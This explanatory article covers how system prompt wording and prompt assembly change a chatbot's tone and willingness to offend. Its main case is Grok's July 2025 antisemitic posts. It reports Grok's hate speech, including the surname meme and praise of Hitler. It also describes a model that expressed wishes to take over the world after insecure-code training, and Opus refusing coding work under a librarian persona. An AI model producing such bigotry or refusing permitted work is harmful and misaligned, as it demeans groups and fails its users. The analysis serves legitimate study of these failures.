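# How system prompt wording changes a chatbot's tone and willingness to offend, and how prompt edits are reviewed

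## What is a system prompt, and who can change it?

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. It usually names the chatbot, explains what the product is for and describes how replies should look and sound. Most users never see it. Because the text applies to every conversation, adding one sentence about tone, such as an instruction to be blunt, can change the replies all users get, even on subjects the sentence doesn't mention. In the best-known case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies in July 2025 after a change to its instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have also had to withdraw changes that had unintended effects on their products.

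A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that extends a text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything written so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. If $s$ stands for the system prompt, $c$ for the rest of the conversation and $\theta$ for the weights, a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ has the probability

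$$P(y \mid s, c; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid s, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The system prompt $s$ appears in every factor, so a sentence about tone is part of the input for every word of every answer, whatever the topic. Markers in the text separate the company's part from the user's, and training teaches the model to treat them differently, but both parts enter the same calculation.

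Many instructions in system prompts are mundane. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes an instruction in Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting.

### How software builds the prompt

The system prompt is seldom all that the model receives. Software joins it to other pieces and sends the result, the assembled prompt. Take an invented chatbot called Marlow, which answers questions on a social network. Someone asks it, underneath a public post, about the city's new bus lanes. The software might put together the following:

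| Piece | When the software includes it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Base text | Always | You are Marlow. Answer accurately and briefly. |
| Fragment | If the question comes from a public thread | Keep replies under 60 words. |
| Fragment | If the user has switched on "straight talk" | Be blunt. Do not soften criticism. |
| Retrieved posts | The ten latest posts in the thread | "Got to work on time for once." "Whoever designed this is an idiot." (and eight more) |
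| User's message | Always | Are the new bus lanes working? |

The model receives all this as one continuous text. Employees wrote the base text and the fragments, people outside the company wrote the posts, and a few lines of code selected what to include.

Suppose a programmer tidies up Marlow's settings page and, in doing so, makes "straight talk" the default. The prompt files are unchanged, but for every user who has never opened the settings page, the model now receives two sentences it did not receive before. That is a prompt edit, even though it happened in the code. xAI traced Grok's posts of July 2025 to a code change of this kind. Fetching fifty posts instead of ten would leave the instructions unchanged but still alter the assembled prompt, and perhaps the replies.

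Slips like the programmer's do happen, including with settings that are not part of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on January 10, 2026 the company shortened the time one of its models spends "thinking" before it answers, on two of the settings open to users. The update also shortened thinking time on a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4.

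Coding assistants also add the customer's own files to the prompt, and the company that made the model plays no part in wording them. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises programmers to keep the context from becoming bloated by revisiting their skill descriptions (short notes on what the assistant can do), task prompts and AGENTS.md files (standing instructions for a project).

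### Prompt edits and post-training

In the notation above, a prompt edit changes $s$ but not $\theta$. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes $\theta$. It requires example conversations, graded replies, computing time and a fresh round of testing, and it produces a new version of the model. A prompt edit can be made in a text editor. Once the company puts the new text live, which can take minutes, the model receives it with the next message from any user.

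Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, shapes the model through training. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values that was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published it in January 2026. It runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Deleting lines from the prompt would not have removed the document's influence, which was in the model's weights.

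A system prompt edit and a change to the model's weights can look alike to users. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a "System Prompt Update" that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On February 10, it announced another update to the same model, meant to make replies more measured and grounded in tone. The February update also applied to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. ChatGPT's own system prompt is not sent through the API, so the second update probably included new weights, though OpenAI does not say.

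A company also doesn't have to release a change, including a prompt edit, to all users at once. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans and for those who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a site that copies such announcements. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change.

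A company that regrets a change to a prompt or a model's weights can return the live system to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies. It rolled that version back less than a week later because automated monitoring had found a rise in content flags. Prompts are much faster to change than weights, but the difference is much smaller when undoing a change because old versions of both are kept in storage.

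### Whose instructions prevail

A model can receive instructions from the company that trained it, the business that builds a product on it, and the user. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are each built by the company that trained the underlying model. The large developers publish documents on how their models should respond when these parties want different things.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers (the businesses) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what developers leave open. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address.

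In September 2025, OpenAI set out a formal order of authority for instructions, with five levels: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the old and new texts line by line, found the order "fundamentally unchanged" in the 2026 revision. According to his post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself. Users can override user-level principles by asking explicitly, and context alone can override guidelines. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. For example, if a user tells the model not to let them order sweets and then asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, but it should place the order if the user acknowledges the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would prefer to let users make such restrictions harder to undo.

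Retrieved material, such as the posts in Marlow's thread, ranks below all of this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version required the model to ignore any instructions in untrusted data by default. OpenAI loosened this a little in October 2025 by allowing a model to sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and has no unintended side effects.

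Some rules in the Spec are much harder to override than others. Under the October 2025 text, the model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example at each extreme. A user's request for help with making a bomb falls under a hard safety rule, which no developer or user can override. A user's request to be "roasted", or mocked for fun, should generally prevail over the Spec's policy against abuse, because that policy has a lower authority. Developers rank above users, so presumably they can relax the policy too. Ordinary rudeness is therefore behaviour that an instruction, such as a line about tone in a system prompt, can change.

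Anthropic's constitution similarly names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. Anthropic has the highest authority, as the chapter *Understanding Principals* explains, and each principal warrants a different kind of treatment and trust. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests.

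These orders of authority describe what the companies aim for. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. OpenAI has measured how often its models follow its Model Spec with an evaluation, a fixed set of test inputs with a score for each reply. On its alignment blog, it reports that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%. The tests cover personality and tone as well as safety, so the figures do not measure how often a model gets the order of authority wrong. Still, someone who writes a system prompt cannot count on the model to follow the Spec every time.

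### Directness and offensiveness

In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model should now adapt its manner to each person, based on what their comments and context suggest they like. Some firmer defaults remain. The model should approach questions objectively and take a particular side only if a user or developer explicitly asks, never because it guesses what someone would like to hear. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts went beyond style, because they also removed or shortened passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. His objection is relevant to any instruction about tone, since a model's manner is hard to separate from how it treats people.

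It helps to distinguish four properties. Tone is the manner of a reply, such as warm, formal, playful or curt. Directness means stating a judgement without hedging or softening it. Willingness to offend is how often a model's replies insult or demean people or groups, or endorse others who do. Willingness to refuse is how often the model declines to answer at all. Suppose a user writes: "My family opened a restaurant when we moved to this country. It has lost money three years running. Should I put my savings into it?" Here are four possible replies.

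- Cautious: "That depends on many things, and only you can weigh them. You may want to talk to an accountant."
- Direct: "No. After three years of losses, your savings would most likely pay for a fourth. Keep them unless you can name something that is about to change."
- Rude: "No, obviously. How many years of losses does it take before you notice?"
- Demeaning: "No. Immigrants have no head for business. Go back to washing dishes."

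The direct, rude and demeaning replies all give the same verdict without hedging, so a test that only counted hedges would score them alike. The insults add nothing to the verdict and, if anything, take the place of useful information, since only the direct reply tells the user what would change the answer. The rude reply mocks one person for one decision, while the demeaning reply attributes a fault to a whole group, a claim whose truth doesn't depend on the restaurant's accounts. Both count towards willingness to offend, but a sensible scorer would not give them equal weight.

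None of the four replies is a refusal, though the cautious one is close to useless. A refusal would be "I can't give financial advice", and a model can produce that sentence warmly or with a sneer. Tone can also change independently of directness, since the direct reply could open with a word of sympathy and still say no. An insult is acceptable when the user has asked for a roast, but the same words would be a failure in answer to the restaurant question.

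An evaluation of a line such as "be blunt" therefore needs separate scores for hedging, insults and refusals, on questions that don't invite insults. To find out which line in a long prompt caused a change, engineers use ablation, which means removing one instruction at a time and rerunning the tests. For Marlow, they would remove "Be blunt" while keeping "Do not soften criticism", then do the reverse, and compare the replies.

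## What did Grok's instructions say in July 2025, and what followed?

People can talk to Grok privately, or they can tag @grok under a post on X, Musk's social network, and get a public reply. Czopek notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that these replies are often under 450 characters. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 came from the public version. In the two days before those posts, xAI changed that version's instructions at least twice, once on purpose and once, by its own account, by accident. Early reports covered only the deliberate edit because xAI did not disclose the other until its apology at the end of the week.

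### The lines xAI published on July 6

The deliberate edit followed weeks of complaints from Musk. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The answer was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In June he asked X users for "divisive facts". Axios's *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that their suggestions included Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". It is unclear whether he meant new model weights, new instructions or both.

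On July 6, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt, which it publishes on GitHub. The Verge reported on them the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. In one line, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In another, it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated".

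Neither line mentions offending anyone, but users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. One reported that Grok had said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new lines, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. He thought their wording was more aggressive than that of an update two months earlier, which had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. When Fortune published his comments on the morning of July 8, the accidental edit had been live for nearly nine hours, but Hansen could not have known about it.

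### The night of July 7 and the day after

xAI gives its times in Pacific time, three hours behind Eastern. At about 11 PM on Monday, July 7, some 31 hours after the new lines appeared on GitHub, the company updated what it calls an upstream code path, meaning software that does its work before the text reaches the model. The update added a set of "deprecated" instructions, ones that xAI had retired, to what @grok received. It stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement, which Engadget quotes at length in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). As with the default in Marlow's settings, nobody needed to touch a prompt file.

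The best-known exchange began on Tuesday morning, when a user posted a screenshot from a TikTok video and another asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent Texas floods, and added a remark about her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Antisemites use that phrase as a meme in response to Jewish surnames. Asked what it meant, Grok replied that radical leftists often had such names and called the claim "empirical observation", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*. In another post, it listed more surnames that it said fit the type.

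Grok had identified the wrong person. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods. Someone using the name Cindy Steinberg had posted about the dead children, but Czopek describes that account as a troll's. Users pointed out the mistake, and CBS News reports that Grok's replies acknowledged it several times, but that Grok then kept posting antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation.

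As the posts spread, users began asking for more. One asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when another user asked why, described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and later claimed that this was satire. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Gizmodo reproduced an exchange in which a far-right user asked for more cases like Steinberg's and Grok named Jewish academics. Grok also posted tirades in other languages. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

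Sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk on July 21 that Grok had repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in one hour. They did not explain in the letter how they counted (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

At around 3 PM Pacific time, Grok described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". xAI disabled @grok on X at about 3:13 PM, 16 hours and 13 minutes after the code change, which is consistent with the company's figure. According to a statement posted on the Grok account within the hour, xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". NPR observed the bot replying only with images for a while before it stopped replying at all. Users could still talk to Grok in private.

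Musk said on Wednesday, July 9, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, that evening, as it had planned before the incident. The apology appeared on Grok's X account late on Friday, according to Engadget, or early on Saturday, July 12, according to Gold's CNN article *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Time zones would explain the difference. xAI turned the public account back on at the same time as the apology.

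### What the accidental edit added

xAI (2025) listed eleven instructions that the code change had appended. Most are ones any company might give a chatbot that posts in public.

| Subject | What the instruction told Grok to do | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
| News | Mention any news, background or world event related to the post | No |
| Banality | Avoid obvious remarks and simple reactions | No |
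| Character | Be "maximally based" and seek the truth, with jokes where they fit | No |
| Offence | Tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct | Yes |
| Scepticism | Be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media, and hold to truth-seeking and neutrality | No |
| Promises | Never promise users an action, such as a change to their account | No |
| Tone | Match the tone, context and language of the post | Yes |
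| Engagement | Sound human and engaging, and leave out what the post already covers | Yes |
| Sources | Give no links or citations | No |
| Uncertainty | Admit to guessing, and give reasons for the guess | No |
| Language | Answer in the language of the post | No |

("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who objects.)

Some press accounts paraphrase Grok's instructions as an order to be "as direct as possible", but xAI's list has no such line. The closest is the line about offence, which goes further than directness by naming a group of people Grok need not worry about offending.

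xAI says its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and then used ablations and other experiments to find the wording responsible. They blamed three lines. In the first, xAI told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The line on tone reads: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The line on engagement begins "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

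According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some circumstances in order to be engaging, so it could give unethical or controversial opinions in response to certain requests. xAI said the lines also reinforced any leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. It particularly blamed the tone line for this, saying it made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

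The Marlow example shows how the tone line could have worked. Posts retrieved from the thread, such as "Whoever designed this is an idiot", ordinarily serve as information about what people are discussing. Once the company instructs the model to reflect the thread's tone, they also serve as examples of how to reply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, such posts have no authority of their own, but xAI's instruction gave them influence over how Grok should sound, even if the strangers who wrote them were neo-Nazis. The next section explains why an instruction about tone also affects the content of answers.

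xAI deleted the appended instructions, rewrote the surrounding system and reran the tests, including simulations of the threads that had set off the worst replies. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. The company says it normally tests @grok's prompt against the range of personalities found on X before releasing a change, but its statement doesn't say whether this code update went through such tests. The members of Congress asked whether xAI had seen any warning signs before the July update, and requested an answer by August 11.

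### How well does xAI's explanation hold up?

The timing gives it some support. The lines added on July 6 were live for about 31 hours without the appended ones. Users complained of a rightward tilt after that edit, but reports date the praise of Hitler and the many remarks about surnames to July 8, after the code change. If the published lines had been enough to produce those posts, they should have started appearing on Sunday night or Monday. The comparison is rough, since offensive posts can go unnoticed until one spreads, and eWeek reports several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

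Outsiders also cannot confirm where the retired instructions came from. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. xAI may have used the line before it began publishing prompts in May 2025, or kept it in unpublished code. Either way, anyone who relied on the public file to learn Grok's instructions on July 8 would have missed the line that xAI considers most responsible for Grok's willingness to offend.

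#### Offensive replies before July 7

Grok produced at least one widely reported antisemitic reply before the code change. A user said that films become hard to enjoy "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok mentioned "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Someone then asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected such themes, and Grok answered yes, naming Jewish executives, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. Axios dates the reply to July 5 and The Forward to July 6. The appended instructions were not yet live on either date, and if Axios is right, the lines of July 6 were not live either.

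The episode still looks new, because eWeek reports that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. Something may have changed around Musk's July 4 announcement, perhaps the weights or a part of the prompt that xAI does not publish. The Independent reports that Grok told a journalist its open talk of surnames "kicked in with my July 5 update". That is weak evidence, since a chatbot has no record of its updates unless someone puts one in the prompt. On July 8, Grok also blamed an "earlier model iteration", whereas xAI says the cause had nothing to do with the model.

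Grok had used the meme about surnames before the July code update. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "the prompts Musk put in a few days ago" had turned Grok into "an antisemitism machine", but he noted that Grok had used the phrase hundreds of times and that the behaviour was not new. In May, Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. The July update can therefore explain a sudden increase in such replies, but not their origin.

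#### Did Grok only repeat what others had posted?

The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that Grok had merely picked up bigotry from its users. He said that in one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread, and persisted even though several users pushed back.

Mediaite's account of the Steinberg thread fits his description. The screenshot contained an insulting comment about women in the military, but the question to Grok was neutral, and Mediaite describes no antisemitic post before Grok's reply. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok later brought up Steinberg elsewhere without being asked. Matching the thread wouldn't by itself explain either reply. Musk's remark that Grok was too compliant doesn't explain them well either, since nobody had asked for a comment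 on the woman's name.

xAI's statement allows for more than that, however. Grok can search X, and CBS News reports that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Posts from such accounts could have entered the assembled prompt through a search even when the thread contained nothing of the kind. xAI also claims that the instruction to be engaging could override Grok's values, which doesn't require any hateful post at all. So Johnston's objection defeats the simplest version of the explanation, in which Grok echoed the people it was talking to, while the broader version survives. To test the broader version, one would need the full text that Grok received before it answered "Who is this lady?", and xAI has not released it.

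#### The role of the published lines

Before the apology, most commentators blamed the July 6 lines. NPR reported that Grok's behaviour "appeared to stem" from them and that on Tuesday xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He argued that telling a system to be more politically incorrect produces a great deal of politically incorrect output.

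As a safeguard, the published line required claims to be well substantiated, but the model had to judge what counted as substantiation. When Grok defended its generalisation about Jewish surnames as an "empirical observation", it presented prejudice as meeting that standard. The appended ban on links and citations can't have helped, because it required Grok to leave out the evidence readers would need to check such a claim.

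xAI evidently did not think the published line was the main problem, because it soon brought the line back. The revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. A later article in The Decoder dates the return of politically incorrect answers to July 15. It describes the effect of xAI's July edits as a push to the right on political questions, which the New York Times measured by rerunning old prompts. A push to the right is a much milder result than what happened on July 8, and it suggests that the published line was not sufficient to cause the outbreak. It could still have made the appended lines more harmful while both were live.

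#### What the ablations can establish

xAI's strongest evidence is its statement that ablations and other experiments pointed to the three lines. Let $r(S)$ be the share of replies that demean people when the model receives a set of instructions $S$. The effect that an ablation assigns to line $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = r(S) - r(S \setminus \{i\})$$

that is, the drop in offensive replies without that line. xAI has not published $r$ for any set of instructions. It has also not disclosed which posts it used, how many replies it generated or how it scored them.

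Even good figures would have to be interpreted carefully, because lines can act together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of replies in hostile threads are demeaning when Grok receives both the offence line and the tone line, and 2% when either is missing. Removing either line then lowers the rate by 10 points, although neither raises it on its own. If instead either line alone is enough to bring the rate to 12%, removing one at a time changes nothing, and the ablation misses both. This could have happened with some of the lines xAI did not blame. The instruction to be "maximally based" overlaps with the one about offence, and the appended line on scepticism overlaps with the published line on media bias. To rule out such cases, engineers also have to remove lines in groups. xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included group removals.

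The result also depends on what else was in $S$. If xAI ran its tests after deleting the published line on politically incorrect claims, the tests could not have detected any effect of that line. If xAI's account is accurate, the three lines made offensive replies more common under its test conditions, but we can't tell how much more common, whether each line mattered separately, or whether the other instructions were harmless.

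#### Training data

xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is plausible for the trigger, because a code update doesn't alter the weights. It does not follow that the weights were irrelevant. The appended lines contain nothing about Jews, surnames or Hitler. Grok could find some of that material in posts on X, but it had to recognise the meme, connect it with a surname and continue in the same vein, and it could only do that because of its training.

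Several critics pointed to Grok's training as well as its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, since developers initially train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. In his view, the models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word, and the July changes encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Mahadevan pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where misinformation is rampant. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argues in *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* that changing the prompts but not the training data will alter a chatbot's style without changing anything fundamental. Before Grok 4 launched, an expert told the Associated Press that a real fix would probably require retraining, and dismissed filters and prompt changes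 as "Band-Aids", according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Value the Markets' copy of the agency's story.

These critics have a good case that training made the replies possible, and training also explains the form they took better than the prompt edits do. But training data alone can't explain why the outbreak came on July 8, because Grok had learned from the internet and from X long before that week. The prompt edits better explain the timing.

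Grok's behaviour after its return does not show how much each set of instructions had contributed to the offensive replies. Between July 8 and July 12, xAI deleted the appended instructions, removed the published line for at least a few days, announced a filter for hate speech and launched a new model. Any of these changes could have made the public replies less offensive. To separate the effects of the instructions, xAI would have to run the old model on the same threads with and without each set, keep the filter off, and publish the results.

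## Why can one sentence about tone change answers on many subjects?

A line such as "be blunt" is part of the input for every word of every reply, but that alone doesn't explain how it could change a chatbot's opinions. An instruction to avoid bullet points is also always part of the input, and nobody expects it to affect answers about immigration. There are three main explanations for why instructions about tone can also change opinions. All three could be true, but they predict different side effects.

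### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is literal obedience. Post-training teaches a model to follow the system prompt, so the model applies a line with no stated limits wherever it could fit. If Marlow's prompt contains "Do not soften criticism", the model will stop softening its criticism of bus lanes, wedding poems and religions. On this explanation, the line changes only the behavior it describes, so Marlow would hedge less about everything without acquiring new political views or an interest in conspiracy theories. A narrower line, such as "Do not soften criticism of code", would confine the change to code.

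Another explanation is persona inference. A persona is the character that a model's replies express. People who write in a certain manner also tend to hold certain opinions, and a model learns this connection by learning to predict their writing. An instruction about manner is then evidence about what kind of speaker is about to answer. For example, someone described as unafraid to offend the politically correct is more likely than average to be a professional provocateur and less likely to be an encyclopedia editor. If this explanation is right, the model will also show unrequested traits that accompany the requested one in the training text.

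The remaining explanation is that the sentence shifts the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token and are updated layer by layer. Researchers can find directions in the space of activations that correspond to a trait. Moving the activations along the direction for rudeness makes replies ruder, and moving them the opposite way makes replies more polite. If the words "be blunt" cause such a shift, it will affect everything that follows, because the model computes each new word partly from its activations for the earlier text. Researchers should then be able to measure the shift before the reply begins, even if the question has nothing to do with bluntness, and undo the side effects without editing the prompt.

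Persona inference is an account of what a model computes from an instruction, and internal directions are one way it might carry out that computation. Finding a direction for rudeness is therefore not evidence against persona inference. It would be evidence against persona inference if prompts regularly changed traits in combinations that no plausible speaker has.

### A worked example of persona inference

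Let $p$ be a persona, with $s$ and $y$ standing for the system prompt and the reply as before. Leaving the rest of the conversation aside, the probability of a reply is

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid s)\, P(y \mid p, s)$$

The first factor is the probability of each persona given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this persona would give the reply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the first factor:

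$$P(p \mid s) = \frac{P(p)\, P(s \mid p)}{\sum_{q} P(q)\, P(s \mid q)}$$

Here $P(p)$ is the persona's probability before the instruction, called its prior, and $P(s \mid p)$ is the likelihood, the probability that such an instruction appears at the top of a text in which that persona speaks. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Marlow has three possible personas and its operators add one line about bluntness.

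| Persona | Prior | Likelihood of the line | Probability after the line | Share of its replies that offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.455 | 0.0001 |
| Blunt critic | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.005 |
| Provocateur | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.2 |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.045, 0.045 and 0.009, which add up to 0.099. Dividing each product by that total gives the fourth column. The provocateur's share has risen from 1% to about 9%. The overall rate of offensive replies before the line was

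$$0.90 \times 0.0001 + 0.09 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 0.0025$$

or about 0.25%. With the new probabilities, the same sum comes to about 2%. For a bot that writes a million public replies a day, that is an increase from roughly 2,500 offensive replies to more than 20,000.

The operators wanted the blunt critic and mostly got it, since it is now as likely as the careful assistant. But the line also made the provocateur more likely, because provocateurs and blunt critics both tend to follow instructions of that kind. The operators did not want the provocateur, which produces almost nine tenths of the offensive replies.

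A differently worded line could raise the blunt critic's share without raising the provocateur's. Suppose "Start with your verdict" has likelihoods of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, because it is ordinary advice for a consultant but an unlikely instruction for a provocateur. The blunt critic's share then rises from 9% to about 17%, while the provocateur's falls to 0.6% and the rate of offensive replies drops slightly, to about 0.21%. Literal obedience also predicts differences between these lines, since their meanings differ, but it gives no reason to expect that the contexts where a phrase usually appears would matter.

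The formula can also explain why offensive behaviour persists once it starts. An offensive reply becomes part of the conversation, so it is further evidence about who is speaking. In the example, one such reply raises the probability that the speaker is the provocateur from 9% to 89%, and the chance that the next reply offends from 2% to about 18%. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 fit this pattern, since they continued even after users had corrected the chatbot.

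The formula also includes literal obedience. The prompt $s$ appears in the second factor, $P(y \mid p, s)$, because even the careful assistant will hedge less if told to. The example holds each persona's rate of offence fixed only to isolate the effect of a change in persona. In a real model, both factors could change at once.

### Evidence for persona inference

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea behind this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit earlier writers with the general idea. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and other sources, and so learns to simulate many kinds of speaker, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They argue that the Assistant's traits largely determine how a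 chatbot behaves.

Much of the evidence comes from training that had odd side effects. In one well-known result, researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming requests, and its output began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. In another, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Both side effects make sense if the training examples are evidence about a speaker, even though neither follows from the content of the examples. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

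A variation on the code experiment supports this reading. The researchers kept essentially the same code but changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it to be insecure. Writing insecure code was then not a sign of malice, and the model trained on it did not become broadly hostile.

These experiments changed the models' weights, which a system prompt doesn't do. Marks and colleagues connect the two cases through work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. System prompts, example conversations and training data could all strengthen or weaken the same directions. Chen and colleagues also broke one model's "evil" direction down into finer components, which included insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Grok's posts also combined insults with conspiracy theories.

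#### Political correctness in the training text

More specific evidence about what a model picks up in pretraining is available for the line about offending the politically correct. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six base models (models that have had pretraining but no post-training) the opening "I'm sick of all the politically correct" and let them continue. Five wrote "crap" as the next word or soon after, and the sixth used a stronger word. Three then dismissed people who say "I'm offended", and two of those also dismissed people who say they are victims. Another two mocked sentences that begin "I'm not racist, but". An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of all six continuations between 0.955 and 0.989 out of 1.

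In another of their examples, the prompt ended with "let's be polite here". The base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B continued it with a speaker who refused to be polite and promised to be honest instead, which for that speaker included calling the other person an idiot.

Duan and colleagues selected these examples to demonstrate a method for removing toxic output, so they don't show how often such continuations occur. The opening is also already the start of a rant, whereas a system prompt is an instruction. The classifier gave scores above 0.95 even to passages that contain little more than mild swearing and contempt, so a high score doesn't imply bigotry. The examples do show that, in the text these models were trained on, complaints about political correctness lead easily to contempt for the people who take offence. Post-training has to counteract that association in any chatbot built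 on such a model, and a line in the system prompt may revive it.

#### Models differ in how much a persona moves them

If a system prompt only adds evidence, a model with a very strong prior for its usual persona should hardly respond to it. Suppose the careful assistant in the worked example starts at 99.9% and the other two personas split the rest in the same nine-to-one ratio. The provocateur would then still be below 0.2% after the line about bluntness.

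Models do seem to differ in this way. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested what happens when a system prompt casts a coding model as a librarian. Anthropic's Opus produced no code in a fifth of cases and added disclaimers in the large majority. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 effectively ignored the persona and did the work. A difference in priors would explain this, but the paper calls this account an interpretation. More training in role-play, or a stronger tendency to prioritize anything in the system prompt, would also explain the result, and the experiment did not examine how the models arrived at their responses.

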